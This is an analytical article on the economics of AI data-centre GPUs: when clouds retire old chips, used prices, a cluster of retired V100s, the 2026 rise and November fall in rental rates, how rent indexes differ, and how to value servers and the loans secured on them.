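Interruptions still cost money. Cui and colleagues describe one error on Delta that took a server out of use for 23 hours. They estimate that large jobs would need 5% to 20% extra GPUs to cover for those that are down.

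### When clouds retired their old GPUs

Microsoft's cloud, Azure, retired its K80 and P100 machines in August and September 2023 and its V100 machines in September 2025, according to Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation*. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s on 21 September 2026, Zeoli reports. Nvidia launched the K80 in 2014, the P100 in 2016 and the V100 in 2017, so the clouds stopped offering these chips seven to ten years after launch. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server, according to Goedecke, so Amazon has kept its A100s longer than its accounts assume for some equipment.

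These dates overstate how long a typical machine served, because clouds keep buying a chip for years after its launch. A V100 server that Azure installed in 2020 would have worked for only five years. The dates also mark when the last machines were retired, and the clouds may have removed many others earlier. Ornn Compute, which sells a rent index, infers a life of seven to nine years from this record. Five to seven years from purchase fits it better, and that is still well above three.

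### What a used GPU sells for

Big cloud companies supply most used data-centre GPUs, usually through firms that specialise in disposing of old equipment, according to Hashrate Index. Cao and colleagues collected prices for March 2026, mostly from eBay listings and other second-hand sellers. The last column shows how much of the purchase price would remain on the books under a six-year depreciation schedule. Depreciation starts at each chip's launch, except for the H100, which is treated as bought in March 2023 for an assumed $30,000.

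| GPU | Price new | Used price, March 2026 | Share of price left | Left on the books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 GB | $10,000 | $60 | 0.6% | 0% |
| A100, 40 GB | $12,000 | $1,900 | 16% | 3% |
| H100 | $30,000 | $18,500 | 62% | 50% |

A used A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory cost $5,800, three times as much as the 40-gigabyte version. The extra memory lets a buyer run larger models on fewer cards.

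For these purchase dates, used prices are at or above the six-year book value. A three-year schedule would value all three chips at nothing. But a company that paid $10,000 for a 40-gigabyte A100 as late as March 2023 would still carry it at $5,000 on the six-year schedule, more than twice what it could sell it for. Depreciation starts when a company buys a chip, even though the chip has been becoming outdated since Nvidia launched it.

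The prices should be treated with caution because, as IntuitionLabs points out in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026), asking prices are not completed sales. Cao and colleagues fitted curves to their data and concluded that GPUs lose value faster as they age, but a curve fitted to a few points is a poor guide to future prices. Extended to March 2028, the A100 curve gives a price of about $10, which is hard to believe for a chip that CoreWeave has rented out until 2029.

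The fall in the V100's price is a better warning. Cao and colleagues paid $215 each for V100s in May 2024 and $170 in July, and by March 2026 the price was about $60. Demand for AI computing was rising strongly at the time, but it did little to support the price of a chip with 16 gigabytes of memory.

### A cluster built from retired V100s

Cao and colleagues, a team led from Cambridge, ran their 128 V100s for a year to find out what such chips can still do. They put eight in each of 16 second-hand servers and joined the servers with a fast network. The cluster cost about $32,000 in 2024, roughly the price of one new H100.

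Standard software usually splits each layer of a model among several GPUs, which must then exchange results constantly. The V100's links are too slow for this, so the team wrote its own software, which keeps each layer on one GPU. The server's CPU passes the results along so the GPU can start its next piece of work.

The table shows how the cluster performed on a 70-billion-parameter model with long prompts and short answers. Costs cover purchase and electricity over three years.

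| | 8 B200s | 8 H100s | 8 A100s (80 GB) | 128 V100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $600,000 | $148,000 | $46,400 | $7,680 |
| Tokens per second | 37,045 | 19,885 | 8,642 | 1,512 |
| Cost per million tokens, US electricity | $0.18 | $0.09 | $0.07 | $0.26 |
| Carbon per million tokens, average Chinese grid | 25 g | 33 g | 60 g | 1,015 g |

The used A100s were the cheapest of the four per token, which supports the case for reusing chips at about six years old. The V100s were the most expensive, despite costing almost nothing to buy. Their price leaves out servers and networking, and counting the cluster's full 2026 cost of $22,000 adds 10 cents per million tokens. The H100 and A100 prices also exclude servers, but the B200 price includes them.

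Per token, the V100s caused 41 times the carbon emissions of the B200s on this model, and about four times on a model with 8 billion parameters. Clean power reduces total emissions but not the V100s' relative disadvantage. On Chinese wind power, the V100s emitted 46 grams per million tokens on the larger model, including a share of the emissions from making them, and the B200s emitted 0.6 grams.

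The real energy penalty may be larger. The published emissions work out to an average of about 72 watts per V100, exactly the same for both models. A V100 is rated at 300 watts, so this looks more like an assumption than a measurement. If each V100 drew 200 watts, the penalty would be nearly three times as large.

Few breakdowns were due to the hardware's age. The team recorded 58 incidents in a year, and resets or restarts fixed 50 of them. The other eight needed new parts: five CPUs, two network cards and one GPU. The team had tested the V100s and rejected weak ones before building the cluster, so a buyer who skipped that step could expect more failures.

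### What stops a working chip from finding a second owner

An A100 that rents for $1.02 an hour and costs $0.40 an hour to run earns about $3,800 a year if customers use it 70% of the time. At $5,800, the 80-gigabyte card would pay for itself in about eighteen months. Few investments pay back that quickly, which suggests that most people who could buy the card have no way to earn money with it.

The physical form of AI hardware is one obstacle to reusing it. The Cambridge team's V100s work only in special server boards that hold four GPUs each, and an NVL72 rack needs a building with liquid cooling.

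Power also affects how long chips stay in use. Old chips replaced by newer ones in a full data centre need another site with spare, cheap power, and fewer sites are suitable for less efficient chips. Lucas says a customer once offered Scaleway about 2,000 V100s for free, and he uses his company's calculations on that offer to argue that even five years is a long life for a chip.

Older chips also lose software support. In August 2025, Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from CUDA, the software that most AI programs use to run on its GPUs. Owners can stay on an older version, but they gradually lose access to new tools and models. The V100 also lacks hardware for the 16-bit number format that many newer models use. People who can write their own software can work around these gaps, as the Cambridge team did, but most small buyers cannot.

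Cao and colleagues recommend using old GPUs for inference rather than training, which needs faster links between chips. A single failure can also set back a training run that has been going for weeks.

According to Cape Fear Advisors, the loan agreements of CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, another neocloud, don't let them sell their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. Vincent (2026) reports in *AI's GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem* that Linda Li of the recycling company Re-Teck advises owners to plan a machine's next use before they first install it. Re-Teck would profit from such planning, but the advice fits the newest racks, whose design leaves an owner few choices later.

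Most reused AI hardware therefore stays in the same building and does different work. A cloud provider can switch an H100 from training to inference by changing the software, without selling it, moving it or installing new cooling. The resale price matters mainly to owners who run out of customers or money, and they are likely to sell at the same time as one another.

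## The rise in rents during 2026 and the fall in November

H100 rents reached their low point in October 2025, at about $1.70 an hour on a one-year contract. Over the following year almost every AI GPU became more expensive to rent, including the A100, which Nvidia had by then replaced twice. Rents on the newest widely rented chips fell between mid-October and late November 2026. It is hard to tell how much the fall matters, partly because published measures differ on how far rents had risen.

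### From January to November

By late October, press reports put the rise in rents since January at about 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. The table shows the changes in more detail, in dollars per GPU-hour, using an index of completed rentals from Ornn, a trading platform for computing power.

| Date in 2026 | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | – | 2.03 | 2.31 |
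| April | – | 3.15 | 4.95 |
| Early August | 2.69 | – | – |
| 7 September | 3.28 | 4.56 | 6.75 |
| November peak | – | about 7.77 | – |
| 24 November | – | 6.53 | – |

The spring figures for the B200's price and its premium over the H200 come from Tunguz. He writes that the premium doubled, but it rose more than sixfold, from $0.28 to $1.80. The August and September figures come from a Korean news report, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The last figure, and the 16% fall from which the peak is inferred, come from *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

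By this index, B200 rents nearly tripled in the six months to September. That is hard to reconcile with the 120% rise the press reported for the year to late October, which probably came from a different index.

The H200's rent rose much more than the H100's, although the two have the same processor. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, so a large model can run on fewer H200s.

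### Why the indexes disagree

In April, SemiAnalysis reported that customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market, nearly three times Ornn's price for the same chip. Amazon sells spot capacity by the hour and can take it back, which makes it quite different from a one-year contract. Each index mixes these products differently.

| Index | What it measures |
|---|---|
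| Ornn | Completed rentals |
| SemiAnalysis, one-year H100 | Monthly survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers; reports the middle half of contract prices |
| SemiAnalysis composite | Hourly weighted average of prices from clouds and marketplaces, with survey data added for the H100 |
| Silicon Data | Spot, 12-month and 24-month rents, tracked separately |
| Platts | Daily on-demand and interruptible prices, since 1 December 2026 |

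SemiAnalysis' two measures of rents diverged early in 2026. The midpoint of its one-year H100 range rose from about $1.78 in January to $2.40 in April, while its composite, described in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, stayed between $2.80 and $2.83 from November to March. On-demand H100s had sold out by February, but on-demand providers usually keep prices fixed and let the number of idle machines vary, so a flat price can hide a severe shortage. The composite also rejects implausible jumps in its inputs and temporarily reuses a provider's last reading when a new one is missing. These safeguards keep out errors but may delay the composite's response to a real jump.

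In December a one-year contract cost 39% less than the composite price, but by March it cost only 16% less. Owners no longer had to offer as large a discount to find a tenant for a year.

Measured rental prices also depend on weighting. In mid-October, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median price in a sample of 36 advertisements was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Suppose one provider rents out 1,000 H100s at $2.60 and ten small ones advertise ten each at $3.50. The average weighted by volume is $2.68 and the median advertised price is $3.50, and both figures are correct.

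B200 rents rose less for longer contracts. Silicon Data's spot price was 28% higher in November than in May, its 12-month rate 22% higher and its 24-month rate 14% higher, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese news brief. A two-year rate is roughly the average of the rents both sides expect for each year. If all three rates had been $5 in May, the 12-month rate would have been $6.10 in November and the 24-month rate $5.70, which implies $5.30 for the second year. On that assumption, people signing contracts in November expected rents to fall most of the way back to their May level by late 2027.

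Platts, the commodity-price arm of S&P Global, has not published GPU prices for long enough to show how rents moved in 2026. It publishes 16 GPU prices a day, covering four chips (H100, H200, B200 and B300), two kinds of service, and two units (dollars per GPU-hour and dollars per million output tokens) (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). Platts also publishes crude oil prices, but its GPU prices will not carry similar weight until traders and cloud companies adopt them.

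Index providers have a commercial interest in getting their own numbers accepted. *The GPU compute index race begins* (Wong and Graham, 2026) describes how exchanges including CME Group and Intercontinental Exchange have been choosing partners among them so that investors can trade on GPU rents. SemiAnalysis has written that few well-constructed rent indexes exist besides its own, but it sells its data and arranges some of the rentals that the data is based on. The safest way to use any of these indexes is to compare it with its own earlier readings.

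### Inference and agents

Most explanations of the rise start with demand. SemiAnalysis pointed to image and video generators and, above all, to AI agents, which are programs that work through a task in many steps and often run several copies of a model at once. An agent writing software may call the model hundreds of times, compared with once for a chatbot answering a question.

The labs were short of computing power. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said the company was making "very tough trades" on projects it could not pursue, and Anthropic limited its newest model to about forty organisations, according to Tunguz. Amazon raised the price of reserving its most powerful Nvidia machines by 20% that summer, as ARPU reported, citing supply and demand.

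Tunguz also argues that jumps in the B200's rent line up with the release of major models, because newer models need more memory. This is weaker evidence, because labs released major models so often in 2026 that one would have come shortly before almost any jump.

Older chips benefited from models that anyone can download. In Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, the cheapest such model completes a task for about a fifth of what a closed model of similar ability costs. A company that rents its own GPUs can lower the cost to between $0.12 and $0.35 per million output tokens, but only if it keeps them fully busy. Ornn earns money from trade in computing, so it benefits if old chips seem useful. Still, the rise in H100 and A100 rents is hard to explain without some demand of this kind.

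### Scarce chips and scarce memory

Owners could not add GPUs quickly enough to meet demand. Servers need ordinary memory as well as the memory built into the GPU, and in early 2026 contract prices for two common types were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost of memory, according to SemiAnalysis, and some operators delayed or abandoned purchases. By April, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

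The memory on graphics cards comes mainly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which also supply the memory for AI servers. An H200 has nearly nine times as much memory as a 16-gigabyte gaming card, and its type of memory takes more factory capacity per gigabyte. The memory makers therefore had good reason to serve AI customers first. The rest of a gaming PC became more expensive too. HP said that memory rose from 15–18% of the cost of a PC's parts to 35% in a single quarter.

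Miners had competed with gamers for finished cards and later sold many of them second-hand. AI companies instead bought the memory before it was built into cards, so gamers cannot expect a similar supply of used cards when this shortage ends.

### Long contracts

High demand and slow supply explain why rents rose, but not why short-term rents rose so sharply. SemiAnalysis wrote in December that the market for contracts of less than three years had nearly stopped trading for most of 2026, because large labs and hyperscalers had taken almost all new capacity on contracts of up to five years. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 gives the fullest account of that post in *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026).

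Suppose 100 GPUs come online in a month and big customers have already reserved 95. If the other buyers want ten, rents rise until they give up on five, although total supply is only about 5% short of demand. Five more GPUs would end the shortage. Short-term rents can therefore rise or fall sharply when total supply or demand changes only slightly, which makes them a poor measure of the whole market.

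Renters of older GPUs made the shortage worse by keeping them. Labs renewed their contracts for H100 clusters, in some cases for four more years and at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three, according to *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%* (gmays). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that Silicon Data had found some customers paying more than the current rate to secure later supply.

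Buyers who fear a shortage also tend to reserve more than they need. In the spring, SemiAnalysis heard of tenants subletting parts of their clusters at a profit. A rent index doesn't show how much of the demand comes from this over-reserving.

### Dearer credit

Tighter lending could raise rents by stopping neoclouds from building. By early November, investors wanted a return of 15% to 16% to buy CoreWeave's ordinary bonds, while most of its existing debt cost about 7% (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*).

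More expensive credit has only a small direct effect on rent. For a GPU that costs $50,000 installed and carries an average debt of $25,000 over its life, borrowing at 15% instead of 7% adds $2,000 a year, or about 33 cents per rented hour if customers use it 70% of the time. The B200's hourly rent rose by more than $4 between March and September. Expensive credit could matter more if it leads companies to cancel projects, but a data centre that a company fails to finance in October would not have opened until well into 2027. Credit therefore explains little of the 2026 rise, though it may hold rents up later.

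### What happened in November

SpaceX, which merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, rents out part of its huge stock of GPUs. On 24 November SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had cut the rent on small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, about what large tenants such as Anthropic and Google already paid. *AI*, a newsletter post (Parekh, 2026), describes the change as the end of a scarcity premium paid by smaller renters.

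In the same report SemiAnalysis said Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering them from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below Ornn's price of $6.53. SemiAnalysis has not made the report public. By 27 November neither SpaceX nor Anthropic had confirmed it, and Anthropic's reasons for not renewing were unclear.

The $5 offer is less alarming than the 23% gap makes it look, because a tenant who takes thousands of GPUs normally pays less per hour than someone renting a few at short notice, and these machines would not be available for weeks. The offer was also higher than Ornn's early-September price of $4.56. The sums are still large for SpaceX, which would earn $2.2 billion a year from 50,000 GPUs at $5 an hour and $2.9 billion at $6.53.

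Anthropic could leave because its contracts with SpaceX are unusually short. According to its stock-market prospectus, the first fixed periods of some contracts end in January and March 2027, after which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

Ornn's index had been falling for weeks by then. On 24 November the B300 was 24% below its mid-October peak, and the B200 was about 9% below its high earlier in the month. In the week to 28 November, one price series showed the B300 falling 5.7% to $10.85, but the B200 rising 4.7% to $9.52 and the H100 and H200 also rising, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

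The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". In *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, brokers told the publication that some AI startups had committed to more servers than they needed and were quietly trying to rent them out. Startups had done the same with H100s in 2024. In the spring of 2026 tenants sublet because others would pay a high price, but by November some were doing so to limit a loss.

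On 4 December SemiAnalysis reported that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 had fallen 10% from October to November, the first monthly fall for many of these contracts (金融界, *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%，马斯克称算力市场已分为两个定价体系*, 2026).

### New supply and a new rule

SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new supply for short-term customers:

- An Nvidia programme with partners such as Firmus and SharonAI is bringing more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years.
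- SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts and plans to offer capacity on the short-term market without signing tenants first.
- About 300 megawatts that foreign customers had been renting need new tenants because of a US export rule.

The Commerce Department rule stops Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. Losing these customers lowers rents just as adding GPUs would, and the machines can stay where they are because tenants can use them from anywhere. The rule should cause a one-time drop in rents, since the Chinese companies can leave only once.

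SemiAnalysis estimates that 50 megawatts can run about 24,000 GB300s. At that rate, the 900 megawatts from the Nvidia programme and the export rule would be equivalent to about 430,000 GB300s, and SpaceX's 3 gigawatts to about 1.4 million. In June JPMorgan estimated that companies would ship 23.3 million AI chips of all kinds in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025. The 430,000 would be less than 2% of the 2027 total, but they could easily set the market price because almost all the other chips are already under contract.

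JPMorgan's forecast also implies that supply will keep growing quickly, with shipments rising 43% in 2027 after 61% in 2026, and each newer chip does more work. But JPMorgan made the forecast before rents fell, and companies may cancel or postpone orders. New chips also can't lower rents until they are installed in a data centre with power. S&P's research firm 451 Research expects that the GPU servers due to ship will alone require more than 60 gigawatts of extra data-centre capacity worldwide by the end of 2030.

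### A glut, a working market or two markets

SemiAnalysis thinks the market has started to work again. It attributes the summer's high rents to a handful of desperate buyers. It considers November's lower rents a clearing price, at which owners can rent out the GPUs they have and buyers can get the ones they want. Buyers can now negotiate for as many as 20,000 GB300s starting in February 2027, which helps startups that long contracts had shut out. SemiAnalysis says the 10% fall in rents does not mean that demand has weakened.

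Musk replied on X that rents were still rising steeply for large clusters with fast networks and falling only for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs that do not need them. He added that SpaceX wanted to rent GB300s for its Grok chatbot, provided they were already running, so that it could keep the unrented part of its Colossus 2 data centre for training.

Musk's claim has some merit, because a lab cannot train a large model on scattered small clusters. But he rents out large clusters and benefits if customers think they are scarce. The reported prices also fit the claim badly, since SpaceX's rent for small clusters fell to about what large tenants were paying. The 50,000 H200s are far above Musk's threshold, and so are the 20,000 GB300s on offer for February. His own request suggests that scarcity depends more on timing than on cluster size, because GPUs that are running now are still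 scarce and those due in 2027 are easier to find.

The case for an early glut depends more on what AI companies can charge than on GPU rents. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, points out that while GPU rents rose during 2026, token prices fell as OpenAI and Anthropic fought a price war and cheap open models improved. Usage has surged, but business spending on AI has slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, said the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most.

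Parekh reports that since late August, B200 rents have risen 48% and Anthropic's token prices have fallen 49%. A company that rented B200s to sell tokens at those prices would need each GPU to produce 2.9 times as many tokens an hour (1.48 ÷ 0.51) to keep rent at the same share of its sales. Better software and smaller models can provide some of that increase, but probably not all of it in three months. Labs with long contracts pay much less than the short-term rent, so companies without such contracts feel the squeeze first.

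The evidence so far supports SemiAnalysis' explanation of the November fall, that the premium on small, short-term rentals shrank once owners had more GPUs to rent out. Whether a glut follows depends on token revenue. If businesses keep using more AI without paying more for it, labs will have less reason to take up the capacity arriving in 2027, and more of them may do what Anthropic reportedly did with the H200s.

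### Compared with early 2018 and early 2022

Rents for the B300 fell 24% in about six weeks, faster than graphics-card prices in early 2022, which fell 12% to 16% a month. SemiAnalysis' contract rents fell a little more slowly than that. But card prices fell in 2022 because ether was losing value, which reduced the income of every card mining it. In November 2026 H200s still rented for 43% more than in early September. An A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run, so an owner renting out an H200 at $5 or $6 an hour is nowhere near having to switch it off. By the end of 2018, in contrast, a typical mining card earned less than its electricity cost.

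Nvidia's sales would not show a downturn yet. The company reported record data-centre revenue for the quarter to October, but its gaming revenue also set a record in the spring of 2022, after card prices had started falling. Both times ether peaked, Nvidia took nine or ten months to disclose the trouble. The same delay after the October 2026 peak in B300 rents would run to July or August 2027, and long contracts and orders placed far ahead could extend it.

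## Valuing an AI server and the loans secured on it

On 7 September 2026 an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, about eight times the $0.40 an hour that an A100 costs to run. An owner can tell from those figures that the machine is worth keeping on. But the price a buyer should pay for it, its value in the owner's accounts and the amount a bank should lend against it all depend on future rents.

### The formula

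A GPU is worth the cash it will bring in from now on, with later cash counting for less:

value = the sum, for each remaining year, of (rent × hours rented − running cost) ÷ (1 + interest rate)^years from now, plus resale value ÷ (1 + interest rate)^years until sale

As under the shutdown rule, the owner stops adding years once the rent no longer covers the running cost, and ignores the original purchase price. Discounting future income at the interest rate accounts for the wait and the risk. At 10%, $1,000 received in three years is worth $751 today.

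| Term | Recent range | Used below |
|---|---|---|
| Rent, H100 | $1.70 an hour (one-year contracts, October 2025) to $3.28 (Ornn, September 2026) | Three paths |
| Hours rented | 60% of the year (Brightman) to 100% (Cheah) | 80%, or 7,000 hours |
| Running cost | $0.30 to $0.40 for each hour of the year | $3,500 a year |
| Interest rate | 5.9% (a loan backed by a strong customer) to 16% (CoreWeave's ordinary bonds, November 2026) | 10% |
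| Total service | Five to seven years from purchase | Seven years |
| Resale value | $60 (V100) to $5,800 (80-gigabyte A100), March 2026 | $0 to $1,900 |

The lower running cost comes from *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, which estimates $190,000 a year for an NVL72 rack, or $0.30 per GPU-hour. This excludes the building, which the paper counts as part of the investment. The example includes the running cost of idle hours, since space and staff cost the same whether or not a customer is using the GPU. The H100 therefore has to rent for at least $0.50 an hour to be worth running.

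An AI server's rent depends on the demand for computing in general. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) found in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* that a leading AI model loses half its share of revenue within about twelve weeks, but they distinguish this from the life of the servers, which can run the next model.

### One H100 under three rent paths

For example, an H100 bought in December 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, is three years old in December 2026 and has up to four years left.

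The first path assumes that rents did not recover in 2026. Silicon Data's index fell from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.10 in December 2025, or about 26% a year, and another year at that rate brings the rent to $1.55. The second path starts at $2.74, the average of completed H100 rentals in mid-October 2026, and falls 10% a year. On the third path, rent drops immediately from $2.74 to an eighth of that, as miners' income did after the Merge.

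| | 2025 trend continues | Autumn 2026 rent, falling 10% a year | Fall to one-eighth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent, year 1 | $1.55 | $2.74 | $0.34 |
| Rent, year 2 | $1.15 | $2.47 | $0.34 |
| Rent, year 3 | $0.85 | $2.22 | $0.34 |
| Rent, year 4 | $0.63 | $2.00 | $0.34 |
| Cash after running cost, year 1 | $7,350 | $15,680 | –$1,120 |
| Cash after running cost, year 4 | $910 | $10,500 | – |
| Value, December 2026 | $12,900 | $43,200 | Close to zero |

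The second value includes $1,900 from selling the H100 after four years, the price of a 40-gigabyte A100 in March 2026. The other two include no resale value.

After three years, a six-year straight-line schedule leaves $20,000 of the purchase price on the books, and a three-year schedule leaves nothing. The six-year figure is $7,100 more than the H100 is worth on the first path and less than half of what it is worth on the second. The three-year figure of zero is about right only if rents collapse. Nebius, which spreads the cost over four years according to Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), would have $10,000 left on its books, fairly close to the H100's value on the first path.

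If the company had bought the H100 a year later for the same price, it would value the chip at $26,700 on a six-year depreciation schedule and $13,300 on a three-year one. A steady rent of about $1.40 an hour for four years would justify the $20,000 figure, and $1.70 an hour would justify $26,700.

The second path makes a three-year-old H100 worth more than it cost. Used H100s sold for about $18,500 in March 2026, so buyers valued them far lower. Part of the difference is the cost of the server, network and data hall that a buyer of a bare card still needs, and part reflects the difficulty of keeping the card rented.

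Even on the third path, the H100 might not be scrapped, because a buyer who could run it for half the cost would make about $630 a year and might pay $2,000 for it.

### Utilisation, electricity and interest

The table shows how the first two values change when one assumption changes at a time. The electricity row is based on an assumed average draw of one kilowatt for the H100, including its share of the server and cooling.

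| Change | 2025 trend continues | Autumn 2026 rent, falling 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12,900 | $43,200 |
| Rented 60% of the time | $7,100 | $30,000 |
| Rented 95% of the time | $17,400 | $53,200 |
| Electricity at 20 cents per kWh instead of 8.34 | $9,700 | $39,900 |
| Interest rate of 16% | $11,800 | $38,300 |

Utilisation matters much more than electricity or interest, because an idle GPU has nearly the same costs as a busy one. On the first path, a drop in utilisation from 80% to 60% cuts the server's value by almost half. It also ends the server's economic life a year earlier, because the owner then needs $0.67 an hour to cover running costs. In a weak market, rents and utilisation tend to fall together, so an estimate that lowers only the rent will be too high.

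### When to replace a working chip

An owner whose building has no spare power may do better to replace a GPU that still covers its running cost.

Suppose a 50-megawatt hall holds 30,000 H100s, which use about 1.7 kilowatts each with cooling. SemiAnalysis estimates that it could hold 24,000 GB300s instead. Running costs would be similar, since either fleet would use all the power. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article, gives a rental price of about $4.00 an hour for a GB300 on a six-year contract. If each GB300 were rented for 7,000 hours a year, the new fleet would bring in about $672 million a year.

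Bank of Italy economists put the price of a GB200 rack at $3 million plus $380,000 for cooling, which is about $47,000 per GPU, or $1.13 billion for the hall. Spread over six years with 10% interest, that is $259 million a year. On these figures, the owner should replace the H100s if they bring in less than $413 million a year, or $1.97 an hour per GPU.

The threshold is almost four times the $0.50 rent at which an owner with spare power would switch off an H100. It also depends on the rent for new chips. If GB300s rented for $3.00, the H100s would be worth keeping until their own rent fell to about $1.17. GB300s cost somewhat more than GB200s, which lowers the threshold, and selling the old H100s would raise it. In autumn 2026, an H100 renting for $2.74 was still worth the power it used.

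### Checking the one-year payback

Some estimates suggest that AI servers pay for themselves so quickly that valuing them carefully seems unnecessary. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* calculates that an AI data centre recovers its cost in about a year. It puts the full cost of one GB200 rack, including its share of land, building, power equipment and cooling, at $4.5 million. In October 2025, CoreWeave and Amazon listed a year's rental of such a rack at about $6.6 million, and Oracle listed it at $10.1 million. After running costs of $190,000, the rack would pay for itself in six to eight months. The one-year estimate allows extra time for overheads, idle machines, breakdowns and discounts on long contracts.

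The rental price is the weak assumption. CoreWeave's list price works out to $10.50 per GPU-hour, while a B200, from the same generation, was at $2.31 on Ornn's index in early March 2026. Few customers who rent thousands of GPUs pay list prices.

| Rent per GPU-hour | What it is | Time to recover $4.5 million per rack |
|---|---|---|
| $16.00 | Oracle's list price, October 2025 | 5 to 6 months |
| $10.50 | CoreWeave's list price, October 2025 | 8 months |
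| $4.00 | Six-year GB300 contract, July 2026 | 1.9 years |
| $2.36 | Low-end average of what Nvidia guarantees neoclouds on GB300s | 3.5 years |

All four rows assume that customers pay for every hour, and none counts interest. The paper says the factors it leaves out "should not radically change the estimate", but the discount on long contracts can triple or quadruple it. The paper also argues from the short payback that worries about depreciation may be overstated. That argument holds at $10.50 an hour but not at $2.36, where a chip that lasted only three years would not earn back its cost.

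An estimate from the cost side has the opposite problem, because it is sensitive to the assumed life. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a paper by hospital-software researchers, puts the cost of owning an A800, the version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China, at about $0.79 an hour. Depreciation over three years makes up $0.64 of that, power $0.08 and maintenance $0.06. Depreciating the GPU over six years would lower the total to about $0.46. If the A800 were busy only 70% of the time, the three-year cost would rise to about $1.13 per hour of use. The estimate leaves out the server, network and staff, so it understates the cost of owning a GPU.

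### Ornn's case for older GPUs

In September 2026 Ornn, which sells price data, published the best-documented argument that old chips will keep earning money. It compared the cost of producing a million output tokens on different rented GPUs, using two models that anyone can download. Llama-2-70B is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token, while gpt-oss-120b is sparse and uses only about 5 billion of its parameters at a time.

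| GPU | Dense model, fully busy | Sparse model, fully busy | Sparse model, more realistic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $0.28 | $0.12 | $0.29 |
| H100 | $0.26 | $0.27 | $0.64 |
| H200 | $0.32 | $0.35 | $0.98 |
| B200 | $0.16 | $0.15 | $0.47 |

The A100 was cheaper than chips two generations newer on the sparse model. The B200 was clearly the cheapest on the dense model, although Ornn had to estimate the A100's speed there.

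The A100's cost advantage over the H100 looks too large. In September an H100 rented for two to three times as much as an A100, and by Ornn's figures it cost 2.25 times as much per token. The H100 would then be at most 1.4 times as fast, though its memory is at least 1.6 times as fast. The discrepancy is probably because Ornn took the speeds from different companies' tests, which used different software. If the H100 were 1.6 times as fast, it would still cost 1.3 to 2 times as much per token at those rents, so the A100 is probably cheaper on this model, but by a smaller margin.

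Ornn's data also show demand for the A100. Between March and September 2026, the share of listed A100s in use rose from 74% to 90%, even though providers listed 13% more of them and the rent rose 20%. The data cover only on-demand listings, a small part of all A100s, and Ornn does not claim to have shown that downloadable models caused the increase.

Its third piece of evidence is the price of long contracts. Ornn's analysts put a five-year A100 contract at 80% of the one-month price, compared with 60% for the H100, 54% for the B200 and 44% for the H200. By the end of such a contract the A100 would be more than eleven years old. These prices are the analysts' own estimates, and nobody is obliged to trade at them. The A100 may hold its price better partly because that price is already closer to its running cost. The A100's price of $1.30 an hour can fall about 70% before it no longer covers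 the running cost, while the B200's price of $6.75 can fall more than 90%.

Ornn's marks for the H100 suggest a steeper decline than the second path above. If the one-month rent is $2.74, they imply rents of about $2.36 in the first year, $1.62 in the second and third, and $1.29 in the fourth. The three-year-old H100 would then be worth about $29,000, which is still above its six-year book value.

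### How a loan on GPUs works

CoreWeave showed in August 2023 that a company could borrow billions of dollars against AI chips. The loan was for $2.3 billion, at interest of 11% to 14%, and Data Gravity estimates that 70,000 to 100,000 H100s stood behind it. Most large GPU loans since then have had a similar structure:

1. The neocloud sets up a separate subsidiary, which owns the GPUs and holds the customer's contract.
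2. The subsidiary borrows most of the cost, drawing the money in stages as the equipment arrives.
3. The customer's payments go to the lenders first, and the neocloud gets what is left.
4. The subsidiary repays the loan over roughly the length of the contract, so that lenders never have to sell a used GPU.

Lenders usually size the loan by comparing the cash that the GPUs will bring in with the payments due. Nishball and colleagues report that lenders want the cash to be at least 1.3 times the payments, which typically allows a loan of 70% to 80% of the cost.

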